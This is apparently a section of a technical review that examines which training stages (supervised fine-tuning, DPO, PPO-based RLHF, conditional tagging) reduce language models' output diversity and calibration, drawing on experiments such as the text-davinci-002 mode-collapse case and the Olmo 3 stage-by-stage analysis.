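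The failure is weak evidence about the two methods at this size, but it doesn't show what happened to variety. By contrast, Lu and colleagues greatly reduced toxicity using PPO on a larger GPT-2. The difference may be partly due to the choice of prompts, because Lu and colleagues trained on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, so bad outputs were common. If Korbak and colleagues trained on samples generated without a prompt, as in their main tests, nearly all the samples would have been harmless, and reinforcement learning would have had few bad examples to learn from.

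### Later experiments with tags

No published experiment seems to have trained one version of a modern model with tags and another with reinforcement learning, then measured the diversity or calibration of each. The closest comparison is in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, which replaced the good and bad tags with written feedback. The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model, and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote a critique of each answer. According to a 2026 survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, such feedback-conditioned training is now one of several established ways to learn from criticism.

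In the first of two training stages, the model learned from a fixed set of its base version's answers, each with its critique in the prompt. This stage is ordinary conditional training with a more detailed tag. In each round of the second stage, the model answered new problems with praise in the prompt, received critiques of its answers and trained on the results, much as in Quark but without a KL penalty. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

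| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 27.0% |
| Fixed answers with feedback | 28.8% |
| Fixed answers, correct ones only, without feedback | 30.4% |
| Fixed answers with feedback, then repeated rounds | 38.7% |
| GRPO | 38.4% |

Conditioning on feedback did as well as GRPO, but only after the repeated rounds. The fixed data contributed 1.8 points of the improvement and the rounds another 9.9, so most of the gain at this scale came from the part of the method that resembles reinforcement learning. The settings also mattered more than the choice of method, since a different batch size for the rounds reduced the feedback method's accuracy to 35.3%.

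In these tests the model always chose its most likely next token, so they can't measure variety. They do show that the model used the feedback in its prompt. After the fixed-data stage, it solved 68.5% of the problems in one benchmark with a fully positive critique and 17.1% with a fully negative one. The base model solved 63.8%.

In one failure that resembled a collapse, the model's answers became shorter from round to round and training became unstable. The model had been trained with critiques in its prompt, and many of the positive ones praised answers for being concise. The likely cause, according to the paper, is a feedback loop in which short answers earn praise for concision and training on that praise makes the next answers even shorter. When the experimenters removed critiques about length, the answers grew longer instead. Repeated conditioning can thus push a property of the text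 to an extreme, as repeated marking pushed the forecast for the villages towards 100%.

GRPO drifted in a different way. Its answers kept getting higher scores from GPT-5-nano than the feedback method's answers, though the two methods were about equally accurate. The paper's explanation is that the feedback method avoids over-optimizing the score. That may be right, but a gap between score and accuracy doesn't show which model gives more varied answers.

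Two other recent papers on tags studied safety. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserted a warning tag into harmful text while training models with 1.7 billion parameters, and *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied when in training such measures begin. Both measured outcomes such as how often attackers could get harmful answers, but not variety or calibration.

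Recent papers have measured output diversity under reinforcement learning, but they didn't include tagged models. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) found that RLHF reduced the diversity of Llama and Qwen models in most of its tests. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that outputs became steadily more alike during reinforcement learning, and that the model's uncertainty about its first token fell mainly after training on high-reward samples. These results can't be compared directly with those of the pretraining experiments, because the models, rewards and measures of diversity differ.

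## Which stage of training removes diversity

RLHF normally begins with supervised fine-tuning, so if a released model's outputs are less varied than its base model's, the cause could be either that stage or the reinforcement learning that follows. Supervised fine-tuning and conditional training both maximize next-token likelihood. If supervised fine-tuning removes most of the variety, a tag-conditioned model might lose it in the same way, and the difference between tagging and RLHF would be smaller than it looks.

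### A preference for 97

The best-known early evidence comes from *Mysteries of mode collapse*, in which a researcher who writes as janus asked text-davinci-002 and davinci, an older OpenAI base model, for a random integer between 0 and 100. Davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Rewording the request often changed text-davinci-002's top number, usually to 33 or 42, and the top number's probability ranged from about 10% to 70%. Apart from a shared preference for 42, the two models' rankings of the numbers seemed unrelated, so training hadn't simply exaggerated davinci's preferences.

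The model's prose varied just as little. When asked "are bugs real?" at a temperature of 1, it gave almost the same reply each time, saying that there was no one answer, often with more than 99% probability on each token. When janus rewrote part of a reply and let the model continue, the model tended to return to the same closing sentence, sometimes word for word. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and by 1.9 the text had become nonsense without first becoming usefully varied.

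The collapse depended on the prompt, though. When the prompt imitated a Python session, text-davinci-002 gave a fairly even spread of numbers, more even than davinci's. The model could still produce variety, but it rarely did when asked a question in the usual way.

Janus blamed RLHF for text-davinci-002's loss of diversity, as did many others at the time. OpenAI then disclosed that it had trained the model by supervised fine-tuning, on answers written by people and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. The next model, text-davinci-003, was the first in the series that OpenAI trained with PPO.

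### What conditioning on a top rating would predict

Supervised training on top-rated samples has nearly the same target as conditional training. The samples rated 7 follow the distribution of the models that supplied them, conditioned on a rating of 7. A tag-conditioned model trained on the same samples would learn to produce that distribution after a "7" tag. OpenAI left out the lower-rated samples, so it needed no tag. Text-davinci-002 is therefore closer to a tag-conditioned model than to an RLHF-tuned one, yet its outputs still lost diversity.

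Conditioning can't easily explain the high probability of 97, however. If the supplying models gave all 101 integers the same probability, labelers would have to give 97 a 7 about 11 times as often as any other number for it to reach 10% after conditioning, and more than 230 times as often for it to reach 70%. Labelers have no obvious reason to care which number a model picks. So either the supplying models already gave some numbers a higher probability than others, or training didn't produce the conditioned distribution it was meant to.

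Both explanations are plausible. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, said that the samples came from a mix of previously trained models and that probably very few came from base models. If some of those models had been through RLHF and tended to give the same number, supervised training on their samples would have reproduced that tendency. Or a few examples repeated many times could have pushed one answer towards certainty, just as repeated training on "I like coffee" makes "coffee" a near-certain completion of "I like".

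### The model that did use RLHF

Janus had done this work at Conjecture, an AI safety company. A later post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, repeated some of the tests on text-davinci-003 and found no collapse onto 97. Across four prompts for a number, the base model's entropy wasn't consistently higher than the tuned models'.

The post also revisited one of janus's examples, a story about a lawyer hired by an AI system, which text-davinci-002 kept ending with the narrator walking out. Given the start of the story at a temperature of 0.3, davinci also had the narrator leave in six of ten attempts. This makes the ending look less like a product of tuning, but the temperature was too low to show that the two models were equally varied.

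The post suggests that the KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks, may keep an RLHF-tuned model's entropy near its starting point. This explanation holds only if the final divergence is small, which a small $\beta$ doesn't ensure.

Readers raised two objections. The first was that the post compared the tuned models with the wrong base model. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 both descend from code-davinci-002, not davinci, and the post's main comparison now uses the correct model. The correction also weakened one of the post's more striking results: on a prompt where the base model had the lowest entropy, text-davinci-002 didn't seem to be answering with a number from 0 to 100. The objection also applies to janus's experiments, since some of the difference between davinci and text-davinci-002 may come from their different base models.

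The second objection was that next-token entropy can miss sameness of meaning. One commenter had found text-davinci-003 far worse than its predecessor at varied poetry, because everything it wrote sounded like a greeting card. A model can have many likely words at every step and still end every story with a wedding party, as Christiano had reported of an RLHF-tuned model. The post's author agreed that the effect was hard to measure, and had tried comparing completions using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) but gave up because similar completions had embeddings that were far apart.

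According to the follow-up, samples from RLHF-tuned models probably didn't cause text-davinci-002 to collapse onto 97, since text-davinci-003 doesn't do so. That inference is weak, because text-davinci-003 came out later and the samples came from earlier models. The episode does show that a model can collapse without reinforcement learning at the final stage.

### Supervised tuning, PPO and best-of-16

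Developers of published models disclose too little about the training for anyone to tell which stage removes diversity. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained their own models in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They started from LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons and used it for PPO, with a KL penalty of $\beta=0.05$.

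A third method, best-of-16, samples 16 summaries from the supervised model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. It uses the same ratings as PPO but leaves the supervised model unchanged, which helps separate the effect of the ratings from that of reinforcement learning.

Kirk and colleagues measured variety within a prompt by drawing 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1, and variety across prompts by comparing one summary from each post. They scored both on distinct word sequences (adjusted for length), differences in meaning (measured with embeddings), and how often sentences contradict rather than imply each other.

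The PPO model's responses to the same prompt varied much less in wording and meaning than the supervised model's. Its responses to different prompts varied only slightly less. The contradiction score did not differ meaningfully in either case. Smaller experiments with OPT, another family of models from Meta, gave the same pattern at several sizes.

Best-of-16 outputs were at least as varied across prompts, in wording and meaning, as the supervised model's. Selecting by reward therefore doesn't by itself explain the small drop in across-prompt diversity that PPO caused. Kirk and colleagues interpret that drop as mild mode collapse, in which the model drifts towards one style whatever the post is about.

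The main results don't report best-of-16's diversity within a prompt, which is where the loss was large. That figure would be valuable because best-of-16 closely resembles conditioning on a high rating. Unlike PPO, best-of-16 also limits how much probability can concentrate on one summary, because the reward model can only pick from the 16 sampled. A summary with a probability of 1% can rise to at most $1-0.99^{16}\approx15\%$.

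Strengthening the KL penalty lowered the quality of the summaries, as expected, but surprisingly it also lowered the variety among summaries of the same prompt. With perfect training, a strong enough penalty would return the model to the supervised distribution and restore all of its variety. The result therefore suggests that PPO didn't reach the optimum of its objective, though it doesn't show why.

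Kirk and colleagues also tested models that follow general instructions and found no meaningful difference in diversity between the supervised and RLHF-tuned versions. They suspect that their diversity measures failed to detect a difference because the measures suit short outputs better than long ones. Alternatively, the supervised model may have already lost diversity before RLHF, because it learned from answers written by text-davinci-003, itself an RLHF-tuned model, whereas the summarization model learned from summaries by thousands of Reddit users.

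All these comparisons start from the supervised model, so they measure the diversity lost in PPO but not any lost earlier in supervised fine-tuning. The supervised summarizer scored close to the maximum on distinct word sequences, so at least its wording can't have narrowed much.

### One model family, stage by stage

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured output diversity at every stage. They used 13 versions of Olmo 3, a family of 7-billion-parameter models whose developers publish the training data and the intermediate models. All 13 come from the same base model, through three lines of training.

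The Think line began with supervised training on about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning generated by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning. The Instruct line branched off after Think's supervised stage and had a second round of supervised training, on about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources that did not include step-by-step reasoning. It then had its own DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero line skipped supervised training and DPO and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

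Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions about values. The table shows the average change in diversity of meaning as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Line | Supervised training | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
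| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, nearly all the loss of diversity came from supervised training. The Instruct line's first figure combines two opposite changes. That line started from the Think model, which had already lost 62%, and a second round of supervised training on a different dataset restored 24 points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to the second dataset's broader range of sources, but that dataset also left out the reasoning and added other tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources.

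Reinforcement learning slightly increased the diversity of the Think line, mainly on code and summaries. When applied directly to the base model, it preserved a median of 94% of the diversity across tasks, and at least 71% in every case. These figures don't rule out RLHF as a cause of diversity loss, for two reasons.

First, the rewards came largely from automatic checks, such as whether a program passed its tests or a mathematical answer was right, rather than from human preferences. These checks often give many different answers the same reward, so training has fewer small differences in reward to amplify than it would with a reward model trained on human comparisons. The training also had no KL penalty. The loss of diversity varied with the type of automatic reward. Models rewarded for following format instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and those rewarded for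 working code kept 88%.

The other reason is that RL-Zero hardly changed the model in some respects. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base model answered 56% correctly on its first attempt. The RL-Zero models scored between 50% and 61%, while the finished Think model scored 93%. In story writing, the RL-Zero models kept about 100% of the base model's diversity, but a language model judge chose their stories over the base model's only half the time. A method that barely changes a model will preserve its diversity, as the weak offline methods did in Korbak and colleagues' pretraining experiments.

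In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning removed only 5 points of diversity on average, but on GSM8K it removed 37% of the base model's diversity.

DPO is the stage in this experiment that most resembles RLHF, and it has the same objective. It reduced diversity by 23 points in the Instruct line and 4 points in the Think line. Part of this gap arose because Think had less diversity left to lose, but the losses were still 37% and 11% of what remained before DPO. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model has collapsed, the preferred and rejected answers are so alike that DPO has little difference to amplify.

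### Errors removed and good answers lost

A fall in diversity can be harmless if the model has only stopped making varied mistakes. To test for this, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct answers alone on six tasks with verifiable answers. Perfect conditioning on correctness would leave the diversity of correct answers to each question unchanged, so any drop in it is a loss beyond the removal of wrong answers.

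The share of the diversity loss that remained was 83% on a test of following exact instructions, between 57% and 64% on mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and under 10% on another. The same training can therefore look like useful filtering on one task and mode collapse on another. On GSM8K, the Think model's 16 answers were so similar that majority voting raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, compared with 24 points for the base model.

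The results also support the objection about sameness of meaning. After training, the score for distinct word sequences stayed level or rose on most tasks, while diversity of meaning fell. For stories, the Think line's wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 and its meaning score fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so someone measuring only wording would have concluded that training made the stories more varied.

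*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, an earlier experiment with controlled training stages, also reports that supervised and reward-based tuning affect the diversity of token predictions and of whole outputs differently. The stage that appears to remove diversity can therefore depend on whether one measures token predictions or whole outputs.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's developers recommend 1.0. Using the same temperature keeps the comparison equal, but the lower setting makes the base model's output less varied than it would be in normal use, so the diversity losses might be larger at 1.0.

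### The data behind the supervised stage

Other recent experiments link the loss of diversity in supervised training to the data and the amount of training. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compared models after moderate and excessive supervised training. The extra training raised accuracy on a mathematics benchmark only from 15.2% to 15.8%, but cut the entropy of token predictions from 0.184 to 0.024. The excessively trained model had almost zero loss on its training examples, a sign that it had memorized them.

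On reasoning tasks, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* found that supervised training made a model more likely to succeed on a single attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts. Later reinforcement learning didn't reverse this decline. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) found that fine-tuning on text from several models instead of one helped preserve the breadth of outputs.

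The choice of supervised examples can affect output diversity even after reinforcement learning. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) trained some models on varied worked solutions and others on similar ones, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning. The first group's correct answers varied more in wording, though the paper cautions that this measure doesn't count distinct ways of reasoning.

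In the simplified theoretical setting of *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), models trained with reinforcement learning explore and learn a balanced distribution over answers. Sinha and colleagues derived the opposite result from different assumptions, so theory alone doesn't establish which stage removes diversity.

The most direct test of whether supervised training must reduce variety is by Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They measure variety by the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

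$$C(p)=\sum_i p_i^2.$$

For the cat names, the narrowed model (50%, 25%, 25%) has a collision probability of 0.375 and the collapsed one (98%, 1%, 1%) has 0.96. The collision ratio is the model's collision probability divided by the target's, here about 2.6 (0.96 / 0.375). A ratio of 1 means the model has the right amount of variety, a ratio above 1 means it has too little, and a ratio below 1 means it has too much.

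Skobelev and colleagues prove that the difference in collision probability between a target $p$ and a model $q$ is at most the square root of the forward KL:

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

If training reduces the divergence to 0.01, for example, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. Next-token training minimizes this divergence, so with enough data and a capable enough network, the model has to reproduce the variety of its training text. The result also applies to a tag-conditioned model, with the good-tagged text as the target.

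With little data, random error tends to make a model too concentrated. Suppose two answers should each have a probability of 50%, but half of all training runs give 60% to the first and the other half give 60% to the second. The average across runs is correct, but every model has a collision probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50. Systematic error can have the opposite effect, for instance when a model starts out too spread out and hasn't yet learned which answers are common.

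Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small instruction-following models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before this training, three of the models had typical collision ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, and the fourth was close to 1. Training on small datasets made the fourth model worse, raising its ratio on one survey to 2.22. After about 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the correct ratio on every survey.

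In another experiment, they trained the same models on accepted human solutions to programming problems. At the start, two models wrote programs with more varied structure than the human solutions and two wrote programs with less, and all four moved towards the human level.

These models had already been through instruction tuning, so suitable data can restore at least some of the lost variety. But the model's probabilities can be wrong even when the collision ratio is exactly 1, as when 80% of a group answers "yes" and the model gives "no" a probability of 80%. The surveys also offered fixed options, which makes their variety much easier to learn than the variety in essays or stories.

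### Training on one side of a disagreement

Supervised training can reproduce narrow data just as faithfully. Dierking and colleagues trained models to favour one side in everyday decisions on which people's values differ, such as whether to put personal choice or the wishes of a group first. They used supervised fine-tuning on three models, RLHF on one of them (Llama-3.1) and DPO on another (GPT-4.1 mini).

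All three methods made the favoured side dominant when a prompt didn't ask for a particular view. With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose that side on nearly all new questions well before finishing the first pass through the data. The change spread to topics the training questions hadn't covered and to answers in the models' own words.

Since the training labels contained only one side, supervised training should produce a strong preference for that side on similar questions. Less expectedly, the models also became worse at following explicit instructions to take the other side, which Dierking and colleagues call a loss of steerability. Under RLHF and DPO, this loss was greater when the KL penalty was weaker.

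The multiple-choice questions in the RLHF runs had only two options, so Dierking and colleagues could calculate the average reward and the KL penalty exactly instead of sampling answers. Sampling noise therefore can't explain the collapse in those runs.

In most cases where the model failed to switch sides, it also could no longer tell which of two answers expressed the requested view. Dierking and colleagues then trained the final Llama models to identify each side's answer. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while the models mostly kept their trained default. Some of the gain may come from the similar wording of the two kinds of prompt.

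Tagging might therefore protect steerability, even when the default output is narrow. A tag-conditioned model also trains on the badly rated text, under a separate tag, so it continues to be trained on the link between labels and the text they describe. Dierking and colleagues didn't test conditional training, though.

### Dividing the loss between the stages

No stage accounts for a fixed share of the lost diversity, because how much a stage removes depends on how much the earlier stages left. DPO appears to remove very little diversity in the Think line but a lot in the Instruct line. If developers had applied DPO to the Olmo base model first, it might have removed much of the diversity that, according to the table, was lost in supervised training.

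Within those limits, the supervised stage is the most likely cause of lost diversity when its examples come from a few models or repeat many times, as in the Think line. When the examples come from many people, as in the Reddit summaries, PPO with human preferences is the best-supported cause of lost diversity among responses to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks has usually removed less diversity, though it can remove a lot on a task with one dominant way to succeed.

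Supervised training can also reduce diversity, so it is too simple to say that likelihood training preserves diversity and reinforcement learning destroys it. Conditional training on the outputs of a few models should lose diversity much as the Think line did, and Quark lost a great deal when it trained only on its own best samples. But the losses of diversity from supervised training shrink with broader data and less repetition, so they aren't inherent in predicting text. It is harder to say whether the losses under RLHF would shrink in the same way, because none of these experiments applied RLHF directly to a base model.

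## Calibration measured after preference training

Training that reduces the variety of a model's outputs can also make the model overconfident. Most measurements come from multiple-choice exams, so they test whether the model's confidence matches how often its answers are correct, rather than whether its probabilities match the distribution of text.

### Repairing calibration with one temperature

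Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's base models with up to 52 billion parameters. The large models were well calibrated on many kinds of multiple-choice question, as long as the prompt listed the options and the model only had to pick a letter. But calibration error depends partly on the question format. Replacing an option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, because even the largest model rarely picked it.

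In a quick side experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested models trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The models looked badly miscalibrated, but setting the sampling temperature to 2.5 largely fixed their calibration on three exams.

A temperature can undo a change that sharpens all the probabilities in the same way. Suppose a base model gives four options the probabilities in the first column below, and on questions of this kind each option is right exactly that often. Training then raises every probability to the power of 2.5 and rescales the results to sum to 1. Dividing the trained model's scores by 2.5 reverses this. Now suppose training also swaps the probabilities of A and B.

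| Option | Base model | Sharpened | Sharpened and swapped | Swapped, at temperature 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 75% | 21% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 21% | 75% | 50% |
| C | 15% | 4% | 4% | 15% |
| D | 5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 5% |

No temperature can put A back on top, because changing the temperature never changes the order of the options. A temperature of about 13 would lower B to 30%, which is how often B is right, so a test based only on the top answer would show no error. But A would get 27%, although it is right half the time. A low calibration error after a temperature adjustment therefore doesn't prove that the adjustment restored the base model's forecast.

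A single temperature also can't restore calibration if training sharpens the model's predictions more on some subjects than on others. Suppose a model is 80% confident on yes/no questions about history and geography, and is right on 80% of both. If training raises its confidence to 94% on history only, a temperature of 2 brings its confidence on history back to 80% but lowers its confidence on geography to 67%.

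Training on correct answers can produce uniform sharpening. When a calibrated model trains on its own correct answers, as in the railway-station example, an answer with probability $p_i$ gets a new probability proportional to $p_i^2$. Sampling at a temperature of 2 restores the original probabilities on every question, and a temperature of 3 restores them after two rounds of training.

The RLHF target sharpens a little less evenly. With a reward of 1 for correct answers, $\beta=0.3$ and yes/no questions, the temperature needed to undo this is about 2.6 where the base model was 60% confident and 2.0 where it was 95% confident. A single temperature between the two would still remove most of the error. This is only a possible explanation of Kadavath and colleagues' result, because they rewarded helpful and harmless replies rather than correct exam answers.

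Kadavath and colleagues mention another sign of sharpening: in earlier tests of gender bias, RLHF-tuned models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature. They also warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

### Calibration by stage of training

Several later papers cite OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) as evidence that preference training harms calibration. According to Xiao and colleagues, it was the first report of a well-calibrated pretrained model becoming poorly calibrated after RLHF. OpenAI also reports that post-training improved GPT-4's results on measures of factuality. Answers can therefore improve while calibration worsens, as happened in the repeated marking of forecasts. But comparing GPT-4 before and after post-training can't show how much of the loss of calibration came from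 reinforcement learning.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, separated the stages by training LLaMA-7B themselves. They began with instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on instructions and answers, using either Alpaca, a dataset generated by an OpenAI model, or OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers. They then applied PPO to the Alpaca-tuned model, using a reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings of answers.

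They measured calibration on three tasks. In the first, the model predicts the next token at a random position in ordinary text, and its confidence in its top choice should match how often that token comes next. This tests calibration to general text rather than to well-rated text. In the second, the model predicts the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage. The third is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

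Instruction tuning generally worsened calibration on all three tasks, and more passes through the data usually worsened it further. Training on Alpaca harmed calibration more than training on OpenAssistant. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to Alpaca's narrower range of answers, which form tight clusters when plotted by meaning. Reinforcement learning then added no significant calibration error, even after three passes. Similarly, the Think line of Olmo 3 lost most of its diversity in supervised training.

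Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for the PPO stage, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of extra ones. In their instruction-tuning experiments, LoRA harmed calibration much less than ordinary fine-tuning did, and the calibration error under LoRA often changed by only about 0.001 as training continued. The PPO stage might have done more harm without LoRA, so the result doesn't show that RLHF is harmless to calibration. The rankings also came from GPT-4, whose preferences may be more consistent than those of many human raters.

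Kadavath and colleagues say they tuned their RLHF models from their base models and mention no supervised stage in between. If there was none, RLHF can harm calibration even without instruction tuning. The two results are compatible if the harm depends on how much RLHF changes the model and how well calibrated the model was beforehand.

### Supervised training on the best samples

*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest comparison to one between tagging and RLHF. Its method, also called SuperHF, replaces PPO with supervised training. In each step, the model writes 16 answers to a prompt, a reward model picks the best one, and the model trains on it by next-token likelihood. The updated model then answers the next prompt. The default run had 2,048 steps.

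SuperHF resembles conditional training on only the text with the top tag, but like Quark, it learns from the model's own outputs, which change as it trains. SuperHF and RLHF use the same kind of reward model, which makes the comparison between them more direct than most.

The loss includes a KL penalty that puts the original model first. If $s$ is the distribution of the selected answers, $p$ the original model and $q$ the model in training, the loss is

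$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(s\,\|\,q)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$

For a given $s$, this is lowest when

$$q=\frac{s+\beta p}{1+\beta},$$

which is a mixture of the selected answers and the original model. At the default $\beta$ of 0.23, the original model contributes 19% of the mixture, so with perfect training every answer would keep at least 19% of its original probability. The RLHF target has no such floor. The floor also protects bad answers. A model that started with 20% obscene cat names would still produce them at least 3.7% of the time.

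Mukobi and colleagues measured how similar the wording of the model's answers was across different prompts. Without the KL penalty, the model earned the highest rewards but gave very similar answers. With a penalty of 0.35, its answers were almost as varied as the original LLaMA's, and its reward was slightly lower. In Quark, by contrast, removing the KL penalty had no visible effect on variety, perhaps because Quark also trained on the lower-rated groups under their own tags.

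Mukobi and colleagues measured calibration by sorting the probabilities of all four options on every MMLU question into ten bins of equal width. They compared each bin's probability with the share of its options that were correct, then averaged the squared gaps. Unlike expected calibration error, this measure squares the gaps and gives every bin equal weight. The table shows the resulting errors, with their square roots in brackets to give a typical gap in percentage points.

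| Starting model | Before | After RLHF | After SuperHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.0212 (14.6) | 0.0162 (12.7) | 0.0158 (12.6) |
| Instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B | 0.0081 (9.0) | 0.0102 (10.1) | 0.0050 (7.1) |

The first row provides little evidence about the effects of RLHF. RLHF didn't significantly raise the reward when it started from LLaMA, so the model hadn't learned much from the reward model. The difference between 0.0162 and 0.0158 is also too small to matter.

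The second row is more informative because weaker training can't explain SuperHF's better calibration there. Both methods clearly raised the reward from the instruction-tuned start, and SuperHF raised it more. RLHF widened the typical gap by about one point, while SuperHF narrowed it by about two. This is some evidence that supervised training on selected answers harms calibration less than PPO does.

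But the evidence is weak. Mukobi and colleagues give these errors without intervals, and every bin counts equally, however few answers it contains. The difference between 0.0102 and 0.0050 could come from a single bin in which one model was off by 23 points and the other was exactly right. PPO was also difficult to tune. In the searches for good settings, 37% of PPO runs diverged and only 15% increased the reward, compared with 85% of SuperHF runs. A better-tuned PPO might have given a different result.

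Mukobi and colleagues suggest that SuperHF improves calibration because its supervised loss rewards accurate probabilities. But that loss rewards accurately predicting which answers the reward model selects, and those weren't answers to MMLU questions. The mixture with the original model could explain why SuperHF did little damage, but not why it improved on its starting point. The improvement might be a slight change in sharpness, which a temperature could also achieve. An experimenter could test this by fitting a temperature to each model and comparing the remaining errors.

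The table also conflicts with the finding that instruction tuning harms calibration. Here, tuning on about 12,000 examples reduced calibration error from 0.0212 to 0.0081. Zhu and colleagues saw a smaller improvement on MMLU after the first pass through OpenAssistant, but later passes made calibration worse. They suggest that the model had become better at following the exam's instructions. Supervised training may therefore improve calibration at first by teaching the format, then worsen it as the model overfits a small dataset.

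### Training a model to be calibrated again

Xiao and colleagues tried to restore calibration with further training. They attribute the damage to preference collapse, arguing that a model trained to favour one reply over another also learns to favour one answer letter too strongly on a multiple-choice exam. Their method, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains the model to give the correct letter on 3,000 questions from three exams. They compared it with fitting a single temperature, testing both on other questions from the same exams and on a science exam left out of training. The table shows the expected calibration error.

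| Model | Same exams: before | Temperature | Fine-tuning | New exam: before | Temperature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

On the same exams, fine-tuning calibrated all four models better than temperature scaling did. On the new exam, fine-tuning worked much better for Olmo and Mistral, slightly worse for Vicuna and about equally well for Tulu. Accuracy rose slightly on the same exams, for example from 62.3% to 64.1% for Tulu.

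The temperature results are less encouraging than those of Kadavath and colleagues. Even at the best temperature, Tulu kept more than half of its original calibration error on the same exams, so its training had done more than sharpen the answer probabilities equally on every question. Training might have changed how the model ranked some options, or sharpened the probabilities more in some subjects than in others, but these figures don't distinguish between the two explanations.

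Xiao and colleagues chose these models partly because they were poorly calibrated, so the models don't represent preference-tuned models in general. They mention that Meta's own tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated in their tests. The experiment also may not include an RLHF-tuned model. Three of the models went through DPO. Xiao and colleagues label Vicuna as RLHF-tuned, but the only training they describe is fine-tuning Llama 2 on about 125,000 conversations shared by users, which is supervised training.

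A second version of the method also trains on the text of the questions, which raised Tulu's accuracy on the same exams to 83.4%. Its calibration error was 0.090, worse than with the simpler version. This version adds a calibration term to the loss, which groups the questions by the model's confidence, measures the accuracy in each group and pulls the confidence towards that accuracy. With only this term in the loss, Tulu's calibration error fell to 0.0002, but its accuracy fell to 25%, the same as guessing.

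Xiao and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off. In their theory, perfect calibration is possible up to some threshold of accuracy and impossible above it. The impossibility is true by definition, because they define the threshold as the highest accuracy that a perfectly calibrated model can reach. But a model with 90% accuracy could become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy if it kept all its chosen answers and gave each a confidence of 90%. If a network can represent such probabilities, the trade-off in the experiments comes from the training method and is avoidable.

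The simpler version of the repair did little harm to the models' ordinary replies. GPT-4 preferred the repaired model's replies to those from before the repair in 46% to 62% of comparisons. A model can therefore be well calibrated on exams and still have the style of a preference-tuned assistant. But because the repair used correct answers, it calibrated the models to the truth on exams, and it gives no reason to think that their probabilities again match the frequencies in any body of text.

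### What developers report

Most of these measurements come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Developers could easily add results for larger models, since they already get a confidence and a correct answer for every question when they run a multiple-choice exam. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the reports they checked on nine models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Olmo 3, for *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. The exception they name among earlier releases is the GPT-4 report. They call their review an illustration rather than a complete survey, so it doesn't rule out measurements by outside researchers.

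One proposal is to report a calibration score with every benchmark result. It notes that expected calibration error alone wouldn't be enough, because a model can bring it close to zero by always stating its average accuracy. It also describes the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the result, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

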